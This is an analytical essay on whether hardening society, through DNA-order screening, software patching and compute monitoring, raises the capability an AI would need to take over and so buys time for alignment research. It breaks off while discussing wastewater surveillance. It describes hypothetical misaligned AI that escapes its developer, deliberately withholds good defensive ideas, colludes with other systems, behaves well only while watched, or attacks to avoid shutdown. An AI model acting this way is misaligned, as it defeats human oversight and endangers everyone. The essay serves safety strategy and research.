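# Societal Hardening as a Way to Buy Time for Alignment Research

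## The argument and the terms it uses

Societal hardening is work that makes the world outside AI companies harder to attack or subvert. Examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, fixing flaws in widely used software, and tracking where very large amounts of computing power go. Most people who favour such work want fewer epidemics and fewer hacked hospitals. Some AI risk researchers see a further benefit. An AI system with aims of its own would need more skill to take over a better-defended world, so hardening might delay the point at which such a system could succeed. Researchers could use the extra months or years to learn how to make AI systems do what people intend.

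The argument appeals to people who doubt that companies and governments will agree to stop building more capable AI. But it has more steps than it first seems to, and each can fail even if the others hold.

### The terms

A misaligned system is an AI system that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Suppose a haulage firm trains a system to plan deliveries and scores it on the share of parcels logged as on time. The system might learn to get parcels logged as on time by any means, instead of getting them delivered. As long as it cannot alter the log, both aims produce the same schedules, so nobody notices. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, stresses that a misaligned system can do well in testing because its wrong objective happens to produce the right behaviour there, and that the difference may surface only after release. Misalignment differs from unreliability in that a misaligned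 planner keeps working towards the wrong end and is more likely to resist correction, while an unreliable one wastes some fuel and may correct its own mistakes.

Many misaligned systems would do limited damage. A decisive system is an AI system, or a group of them, able to overpower human institutions and prevent its own correction. The term refers only to a system's capabilities, whatever its goals. For example, a system might copy itself off its developer's servers, hide on poorly secured computers in forty countries and pay a laboratory to make the DNA of a pandemic virus. It would be decisive if governments could no longer find it, switch it off or retrain it.

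Societal hardening covers only defences outside the AI developer. In the 2025 essay *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, separates an AI system's local environment, such as the internal security of the laboratory that runs it, from the broader environment, meaning the rest of the world. Hardening concerns the broader environment. For example, Microsoft fixed 622 vulnerabilities in a single monthly security release in 2026, a record according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Two Sandbox Escapes, One Coalition, and 622 Patches*. Each fix, once users install it, closes a way in for criminals, foreign spies and any AI system that has escaped its developer's control.

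Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. One present-day example is reading a model's written reasoning for signs of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Carlsmith uses the term "alignment research" for work on an AI system's motives and for close oversight of what it does, and explicitly excludes hardening of the wider world. If hardening counted as alignment research, the argument that it buys time for alignment research would be circular.

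Capability restraint means deliberately slowing or stopping the development of more capable AI systems. For example, a company far ahead of its rivals might use part of its lead to do safety work before training its next model. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. A treaty that halts frontier training in every country would be a much larger form of restraint.

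### The four links

Stating the argument exactly takes a few more terms. The capability frontier is the capability level of the strongest AI systems in existence at a given time. The takeover threshold is the level at which a misaligned system becomes decisive, given the defences then in place. The usefulness threshold is the level at which AI systems can greatly speed up alignment research and defence. With luck the usefulness threshold comes first, and the window is then the calendar time during which the frontier lies between the two. The argument runs:

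1. Hardening raises the takeover threshold.
2. A higher takeover threshold lengthens the window.
3. People catch misaligned systems within the window, and study them.
4. Alignment research advances faster than the danger grows.

The conclusion that hardening buys time for alignment research to make the world safer depends on all four links. Arguments of this kind are weaker than they seem. If each link has an 80 per cent chance of holding, and the links are independent, the chance that all four hold is about 41 per cent.

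Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, deny that hardening raises the takeover threshold much. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that even if the world locked down the internet and every DNA laboratory, a superintelligence (an AI system far better than people at all intellectual work) would find another route. It might found a religion, buy robots and have them build a secret laboratory, or do something no human had thought of. They add that any channel through which it can do good is also one through which it can do harm. A forum post, *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, makes the related point that an attacker that wins in one domain sufficient for takeover has defeated the whole defence, even if the defences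 in every other domain held.

This is a strong objection to relying on hardening against superintelligence. The four-link argument needs only defences that hold for a while against systems somewhat beyond the usefulness threshold. Carlsmith thinks such defences may be feasible against AI systems of roughly human ability, whose strategies people have some chance of foreseeing or at least recognising. Against superintelligence, Carlsmith expects hardening to require superhuman help that people can already trust, which is close to assuming the problem is already solved. So the two sides agree more about what defences can do than their conclusions suggest. Much of their disagreement is about how long frontier systems will stay within the range of capability where defences still make a difference.

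The window is roughly the distance between the two thresholds divided by the speed at which frontier AI advances, so the same improvement in defences might add a year or a week. Research time, the months or years available to make alignment progress before any system is decisive, is different from response time, the hours, days or weeks available to stop an attack or outbreak already under way. A stockpile of masks that gives a city two more weeks to contain an epidemic adds response time. It adds research time only if it makes the attack likely to fail, so that a successful takeover would require a stronger system than before.

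Catching misaligned systems is harder than the word "window" implies. The delivery planner above behaved perfectly until it found a way to access the log. Hardening could make detection even harder. On Carlsmith's account, an AI system goes rogue when it judges its best rogue option to be better than its best cooperative one. Hardening makes the rogue option worse, so a misaligned system that understands this may behave well. That is safer for everyone in the short run, but it leaves researchers with less misalignment to find.

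Even a long window in which many misaligned systems are caught helps little if alignment research makes no progress. Carlsmith considers human researchers too few and too slow, and places much of his hope in automated alignment research, in which AI systems propose, run and interpret the experiments. Developers can also use these systems to make AI more capable, and Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* is part of a 2026 debate over whether to slow that use.

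### How hardening differs from a pause

A pause slows or stops the advance of the capability frontier, while hardening raises the takeover threshold and lets the frontier keep advancing. People sometimes speak of them as substitutes because both can widen the gap between what AI systems can do at a given date and the capabilities they would need to take over.

Road safety illustrates the difference between hardening and a pause. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, from the newsletter AI Resilience, recounts that road deaths began to fall around 1970 while the number of vehicles kept growing. Seatbelts, crumple zones, airbags and changed attitudes to drink-driving made a given amount of traffic less deadly without making cars slower. Hardening is like these safety measures, while a pause would be like keeping faster models in the factory. The comparison favours hardening, because cars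 improved slowly enough for legislators to keep up and cannot try to get around their own safety features, as an AI system might.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, places hardening and a global pause in a simple model. Each developer has a capability frontier and a "safety range", the most powerful systems it can build and deploy safely, and it must keep the frontier inside the range. Hardening the world counts as safety progress, which extends the range, while a global pause counts as capability restraint, which keeps the frontier inside it. The safety range is a broader notion than the takeover threshold, because a developer can also extend it by giving its systems better motives, without changing the world's defences. Carlsmith concedes that capability has many dimensions, and this is true for the takeover threshold as well. A system might be brilliant at breaking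 into computers and mediocre at biology, and whether it could take over would then depend on which defences are weak.

During a complete pause, the strongest systems stay about as dangerous as they were when it began, whereas systems keep getting stronger during the time gained by hardening. These stronger systems may be better research assistants and more informative to study, but they are also closer to being decisive, so researchers have to learn faster just to keep up.

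Pausing and hardening also require agreement from different people. A pause on frontier development works only if everyone who could advance the frontier takes part or is somehow compelled to, which is hard to achieve between rival states. A software company can patch its products without consulting the Chinese or US government. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* presents this as a benefit of defence, since the world may depend less on hard-to-negotiate pauses if defenders gain a decisive advantage in the key domains.

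Carlsmith notes that a pause delays the benefits safe advanced AI would bring, including protection against other dangers. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and Carlsmith assumes a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. If safe superintelligence would remove both, another year of pause is worthwhile when it lowers the risk from misalignment by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks this is easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades. Hardening does not delay AI's benefits, and it can even make a pause less harmful, because better biosecurity lowers the other risks people face in the meantime.

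Hardening and restraint overlap in places. Officials might monitor large concentrations of chips to find a rogue AI system that has acquired computing power, which is hardening, or to catch a company that is breaking a pause, which is enforcement of restraint. They could use the same equipment for both.

### Where the idea came from

The word "hardening" was in use by 2022, when Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI strategy, worked through a hypothetical case. A company called Magma is within a year of building AI that would transform the world, and has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. Hardening depends on Magma first building a system that is both powerful and reliably aligned. Magma then spreads such systems through the economy, where they patch security holes, raise the alarm about suspicious activity and compete with any misaligned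 AI for money and influence. The purpose is to protect the world from less careful developers. Alignment research on still stronger systems continues during this phase. Karnofsky also allowed that attack might be easier than defense, so that dangerous systems could do catastrophic damage even if the safe ones had several times their resources.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines the idea more carefully and does not tie it to aligned AI. It distinguishes measures that change which AI capabilities exist or who can use them from "adaptation", which reduces the expected harm when both stay the same. Cutting emissions and building flood defences differ in the same way in climate policy. Adaptation can intervene at three points. For example, if a terrorist group might use AI to attack a power grid, governments can make the attempt harder or riskier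 (avoidance), operators can stop it from succeeding (defence), and hospitals can keep backup generators in case it succeeds (remedy).

Bernardi and colleagues base their case on the spread of AI. Training a model to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million in computing at the time, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, controlling every developer becomes impractical, and society has to cope with the systems that controls fail to stop. Bernardi and colleagues want companies to release new models in stages so that society has longer to adapt. In this recommendation, restraint by companies buys time for hardening, whereas the argument examined here is that hardening buys time for alignment research.

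Carlsmith gave the argument its present form in 2025, in the essay *AI for AI safety*. The essay's central concept is a "sweet spot", a zone of capability that meets two conditions. First, the strongest AI systems can radically improve safety, if people can get that work out of them. Second, disempowering humanity is "not an option" for those systems, meaning that no attempt would have more than a trivial chance of success given the countermeasures in place. In the terms above, the frontier in this zone has passed the usefulness threshold but not the takeover threshold.

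The sweet spot is defined partly by the available countermeasures, so improving them widens it, and AI systems can help improve them. These systems might prove large amounts of code secure, watch for rogue AI activity, detect attempts at manipulation, or speed up the design of diagnostics and vaccines. Carlsmith sketches a strategy of reaching or creating the sweet spot, staying in it as long as possible, and using the time for a great deal of AI-assisted safety work. Staying there may require considerable restraint, so Carlsmith does not present hardening as a substitute for a pause. A pause would be more useful inside the sweet spot than before it, because AI systems could then contribute to the work the pause was meant to allow.

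Carlsmith is unsure that the sweet spot exists. AI systems might become able to disempower humanity before they become useful enough, or at the same time. The sweet spot might be so narrow that rapid AI progress passes through it before anyone can benefit. People might also fail to get useful safety work out of systems that are capable of it. Staying in the sweet spot is uncomfortable too, since the systems there may be unable to take over only because the countermeasures hold. Beyond it is what Carlsmith calls the "spicy zone", where AI systems could disempower humanity and people rely on them to choose not to.

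Many people want similar defences but have no interest in buying time for research. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recommend screening synthetic DNA orders, paying outsiders who report software flaws, and helping schools, hospitals and power grids to test their own security. They are concerned about people misusing AI. They prefer resilience to restrictions on AI companies, which they think would delay dangerous capabilities by a few months at most. They admit that resilience depends on patient, many-sided policymaking, which the United States government has not done well lately.

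Their case for hardening holds even if all four links above fail, but the two camps would not necessarily fund the same defences. A defence against misuse is worthwhile if it stops criminals who use widely available AI models, but to raise the takeover threshold, it has to stop the strongest misaligned system in existence on every route that system might take.

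## How a higher takeover threshold becomes extra time

A little algebra gives the calendar time that an improvement in defences buys. Let C stand for the capability frontier, T for the takeover threshold, U for the usefulness threshold and W for the window. If C rises at a steady rate g, then:

W = (T − U) / g

If defenders raise T by an amount D, frontier AI capability has to rise by a further D to reach the threshold. At a rate of progress g, this takes an extra D/g. Slowing AI development lowers g, so hardening and restraint make each other more valuable. If developers halved the rate of progress, every improvement in defences would add twice as much time.

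### From capability points to months

Nobody knows how to measure T, U or D. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) compare AI capability with society's capacity to control it, and admit that neither has an agreed scale.

The frontier is easier to track, at least roughly. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method, found that estimated capability had risen in a straight line over time, even though the method doesn't use dates. Epoch AI chose the index's arbitrary scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete, as measured by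 the evaluator METR.

The index can illustrate the arithmetic, but it does not measure the ability to take over. A specialised system may score low on it and still excel at something that matters a great deal for takeover, such as breaking into computers. Equal gains on the index also need not be equal steps towards takeover, because ten points might add nothing and the next point might add the one skill that a plan was missing.

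The highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Subject to the warning above, defences that raise T by 7 points would buy six months at that rate. If progress were six times as fast, they would buy one month. Among models without this kind of reasoning, the highest score rose by only 6 points a year, so the same 7 points would have bought 14 months.

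Growth may also speed up along the way, especially if AI systems do more of the research that improves AI. Suppose it starts at 14 points a year and doubles every six months. Seven points then buy about 4.6 months if the frontier reaches the old threshold today. If it reaches the old threshold a year from now, growth has risen to 56 points a year and the same 7 points buy about 1.4 months. For growth that keeps doubling, the general formula is:

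extra time = ln(1 + kD/g) / k

Here g is the growth rate when the frontier reaches the old threshold, and k is 0.69 divided by the doubling time. Because of the logarithm, each further point of defence adds less time than the one before.

| Growth of the index | Time from raising T by 7 points | Time from raising T by 14 points |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, 6 points a year | 14 months | 28 months |
| Steady, 14 points a year | 6 months | 12 months |
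| Steady, 84 points a year | 1 month | 2 months |
| 14 points a year now, doubling every six months; frontier reaches the old threshold today | 4.6 months | 7.5 months |
| 14 points a year now, doubling every six months; frontier reaches the old threshold in a year | 1.4 months | 2.6 months |

The extra time gained by raising the takeover threshold, T, depends on how fast AI is progressing when the frontier reaches the old threshold. If a city installs air filters in 2027, and the frontier would have reached T in 2029 without them, the time gained depends on the rate of progress in 2029. Building defences early, while progress is slow, therefore doesn't make each point added to T add more time. The reason to start early is that filters take years to install, and a defence that isn't in place when the frontier reaches the old threshold adds nothing to T.

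Even if defenders knew T exactly, they could not predict with much precision when AI would reach it. Epoch AI extrapolates its trend to early December 2026 and gives a 90 per cent prediction interval of 165 to 175 for the next record score. Those ten points are more than eight months of progress at the trend rate, which is longer than the delay that 7 points of hardening would produce.

T can also change over time. If defences improve continuously and raise T by h points a year, the gap between the frontier and T closes at g − h points a year. A gap of 28 points lasts two years at 14 points a year if T stays fixed, and 2.8 years if T rises by 4 points a year. T can also fall, for example if a country puts AI systems in charge of its drones, factories and power stations, because a misaligned system would then not need to seize them. If such changes lower T by 4 points a year, the same gap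 lasts about 19 months. T could therefore fall even if a hardening programme met all its goals.

### The weakest route sets the threshold

A misaligned system needs only one way to take over. T is therefore the lowest of the thresholds of all the possible routes:

T = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system could take over by engineering a pandemic at a capability of 100, by cyberattack at 104, and by manipulating officials at 120. T is then 100. If a large biosecurity programme raises the capability needed for the pandemic route by 20 points, to 120, T rises by only 4, because a system at 104 can still take over by cyberattack. If capability grows by 14 points a year, the programme adds less than three and a half months.

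If a cyber defence programme then adds 16 points to the cyberattack route, T rises from 104 to 120. This is four times the gain from the biosecurity programme, but the cyber programme would have gained nothing if it had come first. Together, the two programmes gain 20 points, or about 17 months, and there is no sensible way to divide that gain between them. We therefore can't say how much time biosecurity adds without specifying the state of the other defences.

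People who favour hardening often compare layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up. Such layers work along a single route to takeover. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* gives an example of a route with several steps: a system escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to do so again. The system has to manage every step, so the hardest step sets the threshold for the route, and defenders can block the route by making any one step hard enough. But these layers do not protect against other routes, such as a pandemic.

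Hardening a step that many routes share is therefore valuable. If the pandemic and the cyberattack in the example both required a large amount of stolen computing power, and defenders raised the difficulty of stealing it to 115, both routes would move to 115 at once. T would rise by 15, with no separate work on viruses or software. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that blocking one essential step lowers the risk from that route, but that judging overall risk requires examining the alternative routes and any weaknesses they share.

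Even the lowest threshold may overstate how safe defenders are, because real thresholds are not sharp. For example, if a system can try ten independent routes, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 per cent, even though no single route looks like much of a threat.

### Whether defences raise the threshold at all

All of this assumes that D is greater than zero, and the evidence for that is thin. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to make society resilient to AI as uneven and largely untested, and the balance between offensive and defensive uses of AI as uncertain. Much of the debate has instead focused on imagined scenarios, above all AI 2027, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025.

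In the darker of the two endings of the scenario AI 2027, OpenBrain, a leading American company, builds superhuman AI systems and wrongly believes they are aligned. By 2030, an AI called Consensus-1 controls most of the world. It releases biological weapons that spread silently through the major cities, then sends drones after the survivors.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the attacker in the AI 2027 story gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are today. He points out that people in the same story have cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. A world that can do that can also put filters, ultraviolet lamps and virus sensors in its buildings. Buterin guesses that better air would cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of four, telling people at once when they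 are infected by a factor of three, and modest boosts to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, which together make a factor of 18. Each case of measles infects roughly 12 to 18 people in a population without immunity, so this would be just about enough to stop it.

Buterin expects defenders to win in software security in the long run. If only an attacker had a superhuman bug-finder, they would find plenty of bugs, but developers with the same tool can remove the bugs before they release the code. People could guard against manipulation by using their own AI systems to check what they are told. These systems would not need to be as clever as the manipulator, since the people they help are also thinking. If only a few politicians, officials and programmers make the decisions that matter, they need such systems most.

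Buterin concludes that how easily the leading AI could defeat everyone else is "a knob" that people can turn. On this view, T can rise, but only if local authorities run physical security without being controlled by the leading AI, and that AI can neither hack every country's defences at once nor control information so completely that nobody bothers to defend themselves. Buterin also thinks that defences can help without guaranteeing victory, because an AI that already holds a powerful position might decide not to risk an attack that would probably fail in part.

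The deterrence argument works best for an AI that loses little by waiting. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* considers an AI that expects its developer to shut it down or delete it. Such an AI might prefer a small chance of taking over to certain defeat. It might also overestimate its chances. Hardening would still make its attack more likely to fail, but might not stop the AI from trying.

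Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepts that a careful rival with an aligned superintelligence could foil any particular plan, including one that uses biological weapons, and that longer timelines would leave more room for defensive technology. Kokotajlo objects that nobody in the scenario could build the defences. By 2028, OpenBrain and its Chinese counterpart have absorbed or crushed their competitors, and nobody has an aligned system near the frontier that could supply the loyal advisers or the wearable vaccine printers. Surviving the first strike would not be enough either. France might make its power grid impossible to hack and still face an army of robots that misaligned systems had built in the world's two largest economies.

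The alignment researcher Abram Demski made the point more sharply in a comment on Kokotajlo's post. In this future, AI develops all the defensive technologies, and the best AI systems all belong to the same misaligned coalition. These systems could fail to invent a defence that would block a takeover, or produce a poor version of it. D in the formula would then be zero, or perhaps negative if people relied on a defence with a hidden flaw. Demski doubts that more competition would help much, because even hundreds of companies would train their systems with similar methods on similar data.

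Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies rapid AI progress, replied that the systems could not withhold good work without risk. OpenBrain's staff could ask an AI system for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts came up with an excellent idea that the system should have found, this would be some evidence that the system was holding back. Staff could then train it to stop, which might even remove the misalignment. Davidson admitted that a company would probably not go to so much trouble, and that it was unclear how much the exercise would help.

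Kokotajlo doubted that people could agree on what the missing idea meant. Outside experts could easily list ten reforms that would stop OpenAI from gaining too much unaccountable power. OpenAI is probably doing few of them, yet people don't agree that this proves bad intentions. An AI system could likewise run several showy defensive projects and neglect the ones that would get in its way. Lukas Finnveden, another AI researcher, thought the comparison too pessimistic. If OpenBrain's whole staff wanted the defences, the pressure would be more like the US government and civil society together pressuring OpenAI than a few charities doing so. Kokotajlo conceded this, but had been imagining a company whose leaders trusted the AI and worried about China.

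Davidson's test is useful only if the people in charge are suspicious enough to run it and human experts can still recognise a good idea. The experts become less likely to manage this as the frontier moves further beyond them. Both conditions are easier to meet near the start of the window.

They also disagreed about timing. Kokotajlo feared that aligned systems six months behind the leader would lose, and would have been more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the frontier. Even then, at least one of them would need aligned AI, and aligning it would probably delay that company by more than three months. Davidson thought a six-month lag was tolerable, because building the physical infrastructure for a takeover would take years. This matters for D/g because a system that needs factories and robots before it can win would win some time after it has the necessary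 skill, and defenders would also have that time to respond.

Demski's objection is strongest for defences that only frontier systems could design, at a stage when those systems are already scheming together. It applies much less to ventilation, mask stockpiles or the repair of known software flaws, which people can build and test themselves, but these ordinary measures probably add the least against a very capable attacker. People also may not build the defences they could. Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on the same post, asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that other AI systems had encouraged, if defence keeps up with attack so naturally. One missing product is weak evidence about what is possible, but it suggests that useful defences may not get built by default.

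### Routes nobody has thought of

Defenders can only close the routes they know about, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to find others. In the earlier example, a system could take over by pandemic at 100, by cyberattack at 104 and by manipulation at 120. If there were also a method at 112 that nobody had thought of, then by the weakest-route rule T would rise no higher than 112, even if defenders made every known route impossible.

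Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI able to repair the entire internet so well that a superintelligence could find no gap would almost certainly be dangerous itself. Both points seem right about superintelligence, but hardening only has to hold for a while against weaker systems. In the example, closing the known routes still raises T from 100 to 112, which adds about ten months at 14 points a year. In a comment on *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Seth Herd reached a similar conclusion, calling such defences a stopgap that provides months to years of improved safety.

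The drawback of this reply is that it puts a ceiling on D, and nobody knows how high that ceiling is. Also, at 84 points a year, the same 12 points add less than two months.

Some defences cover routes that their builders never considered. An air filter, for example, removes viruses that nobody has identified. Buterin prefers this kind of protection, which he calls armouring the sheep, to hunting down all the wolves, because a powerful AI could take over a worldwide system for finding and stopping attackers and use it as a weapon. Kokotajlo agrees that armour is better where it is feasible, but notes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since people can't wear body armour all day. For superintelligence, he thinks the best strategy is to ensure that the most powerful systems at any given time are aligned, which hardening cannot do.

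### Whether there is a window at all

The formula for W also assumes that U is lower than T. On what Carlsmith calls the "no sweet spot" view, U is at least as high as T and might be higher.

In that case a modest amount of hardening does not open a window. If T is 10 points below U, raising T by 7 points leaves it 3 points short. Raising it by 17 opens a window of 7 points, or six months at 14 points a year. The 7-point increase still adds six months of research time by delaying the first decisive system, but human researchers would have to use that time without the AI help that much of the plan depends on.

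The main reason to expect no window is that alignment research and takeover draw on similar skills. A system that can work out how another AI's training went wrong probably understands how to mislead the people who oversee its own. Carlsmith lists this among the three most basic objections to using AI for safety work, and says it implies that people must make radical progress on alignment before AI can safely help. He attributes the most pessimistic version of this view to the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Yudkowsky and Soares. They think human researchers would have to enhance their own intelligence before they could make that progress, probably during a long global pause.

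However, there is a decent case that an AI could be useful for alignment research without being capable of takeover. Human alignment researchers do useful work, and none of them could overthrow a government. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an AI acting on its own would need not only raw capability but also autonomy, access to outside systems and the ability to persist. A research assistant can design experiments with very little of the last three. But a company might run a hundred thousand copies of the assistant, and T depends on what they could do together. The gap between U and T may therefore depend partly on whether the copies can secretly coordinate.

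U may also differ between kinds of safety work. Carlsmith suggests that AI might be able to help rivals reach agreements before it can do alignment research. There could then be a window for diplomacy but not for the research that hardening is supposed to protect.

Even if a window exists, AI may go through it too quickly for it to matter. With steady growth of 14 points a year, a one-year window needs T to be 14 points above U. If growth instead starts at 14 points a year, doubles every six months, and brings the frontier to U a year from now, a one-year window needs a gap of about 121 points. That is almost twice the 66-point difference between Epoch AI's scores for Meta's LLaMA-7B, a small model from February 2023 (96), and Claude Fable 5, which held the record in June 2026 (162).

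Filters, patches and chip inspections seem unlikely to raise T that much. A short window might still be worth having if AI systems also sped up alignment research by doing it themselves. Otherwise, anyone who expects growth like this should put most of their effort into reducing g, and rely on hardening mainly to extend the time gained by the slowdown.

One difficulty with that combination is knowing when to slow down. Restraint is most useful between U and T, and nobody can say with confidence where either of them is. Carlsmith thinks people are right to be sceptical of plans to race ahead and then slow down on entering that window. The developer may slow down too late or not at all, and the race will have built up momentum. Practising restraint earlier could make it easier later, since governments and companies would already have some experience of agreeing to it and checking that others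 complied.

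## What biosecurity adds to the window

Biosecurity lengthens the window only if a misaligned system would need a pathogen to take over, or would find takeover much harder without one. In AI 2027, a misaligned system releases pathogens that kill nearly everyone. A system could also threaten to release a pathogen unless governments left it alone, or start a smaller epidemic to keep them busy. Biosecurity does nothing against a plan that relies instead on manipulating officials or controlling an army's robots.

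An AI system that still needed people to run its power stations and repair its computers would have little reason to start by killing everyone. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin recounts that the AI in that scenario first spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Until a system has similar infrastructure, it seems more likely to use biology for threats and smaller epidemics.

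All these plans require the system to choose or design a pathogen, obtain the genetic material, have someone turn it into a live organism in a laboratory, and release it. DNA screening makes the material harder to obtain. Surveillance, masks, clean air and vaccines help after the release.

The laboratory work is itself an obstacle. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, describes a trial in which 153 novices did eight weeks of laboratory experiments. AI models from mid-2025 did not substantially help novices complete the full set of tasks needed to build a virus, though those with access to the models did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. Sentinel Bio's staff expect later models to help more. A misaligned system might also get skilled people to do the work.

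### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make synthetic DNA can use software to compare orders with known dangerous sequences and have staff look into each customer's employer and publications. Sentinel Bio and its partners assessed more than 200 other points where defenders might intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising as this screening. Nearly every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA, and only about 200 companies worldwide make it in gene-length pieces. Stocks of live pathogens are a comparably important weak point, because anyone who has a live sample doesn't need to build a genome.

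The screening software does well in tests. NIST, the US standards agency, offers suppliers a monthly test. Its *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* reports a median sensitivity of 0.9675 for July 2026, so a typical supplier flagged about 97 of every 100 dangerous sequences. In a separate blinded comparison, *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, every screening tool exceeded 95 per cent.

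Those suppliers knew they were taking a test, and companies that don't screen have no reason to take it. Results from real orders are less reassuring. When NIST placed twelve orders containing fragments of viral genomes, suppliers followed up on nine and processed three without questions, in some cases perhaps because they recognised NIST as a legitimate customer. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes a 2024 test in which 36 of 38 companies filled the order. Critics have disputed the methods of such tests, but IFP reports that several unpublished studies also found screening across the industry inadequate.

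Governments have begun to require screening. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that will require everyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check orders and customers and report the orders they flag. Privately funded buyers are exempt, as the security non-profit NTI explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* In a Chinese news report, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) quotes the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall's concern that the policy applies only to new machines, not those already in laboratories.

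Elsewhere the rules are weaker or unfinished. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect the European Union to adopt mandatory screening in 2027, with fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's global revenue. Britain has voluntary guidance, and its ministers were considering legislation in August, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). China has no national rule, although its largest suppliers have joined an industry group whose members screen orders.

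This patchwork matters because partial screening may achieve very little. In Sentinel Bio's modelling, the benefit stays small until 50 to 60 per cent of suppliers screen, and then rises quickly. The organisation wants more than 80 per cent to screen by 2030. The United States has 25 per cent of gene-length suppliers, the EU has 11 per cent and China has 33 per cent, so rules covering every American and EU supplier would reach only 36 per cent. Voluntary screening adds to the total, and foreign companies that want American customers have a reason to comply with American rules. Mehta and Hopkins think rules covering the whole US market could reach roughly half of global orders.

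Sentinel Bio also wants 90 per cent of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent of suppliers screened orders and 90 per cent of those recognised dangerous sequences, an attacker choosing a supplier at random would fail 72 per cent of the time. But if a refusal had no further consequences, the attacker could keep trying and would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts.

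Screening therefore depends heavily on what happens after a refusal. IFP compares screening to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that let police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which ones did. The comparison fits human criminals, who can go to prison, but is weaker for a misaligned system, which risks little by placing an order unless investigators can trace the order to the system.

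Screening is cheap. One study put the cost of checking a customer at $1.18 with AI assistance, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer, while a typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026), which Sentinel Bio commissioned, estimates that mandatory screening would avoid about €6 of losses for every €1 spent. The estimate counts accidents and deliberate misuse, so screening would be worth paying for even if it gave alignment researchers no extra time.

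Building the system takes much longer than the shorter windows in the earlier calculations. President Trump ordered a new US screening policy in May 2025, and it takes full effect in October 2027, 29 months later. The frontier advances about 34 points in that time, at 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index. NIST must also write the standards and test the software without guaranteed funding. Improving an existing system can be much quicker. In 2025 researchers found that some AI-redesigned proteins could get past screening software, and companies shipped fixes before the study appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

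Even supporters of screening are unsure how far it raises the takeover threshold. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Sentinel Bio's November update, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) write that new laboratory techniques and AI agents have made many current safeguards inadequate without further work. They are optimistic about the fixes but prepared to give screening a lower priority if it becomes less reliable. Yudkowsky and Soares, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, ask whether some laboratory somewhere would make suspicious DNA for a high enough price. Screening probably helps most against AI systems that still depend on ordinary suppliers, and little against one that can run its own laboratory.

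### Detecting an outbreak early

Infected people shed viruses into sewage, often before they feel ill, so testing wastewater can reveal an outbreak before hospitals notice it. Most wastewater programmes set up during the covid pandemic use PCR, a method that finds only sequences chosen in advance. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, including that of viruses nobody has seen before.

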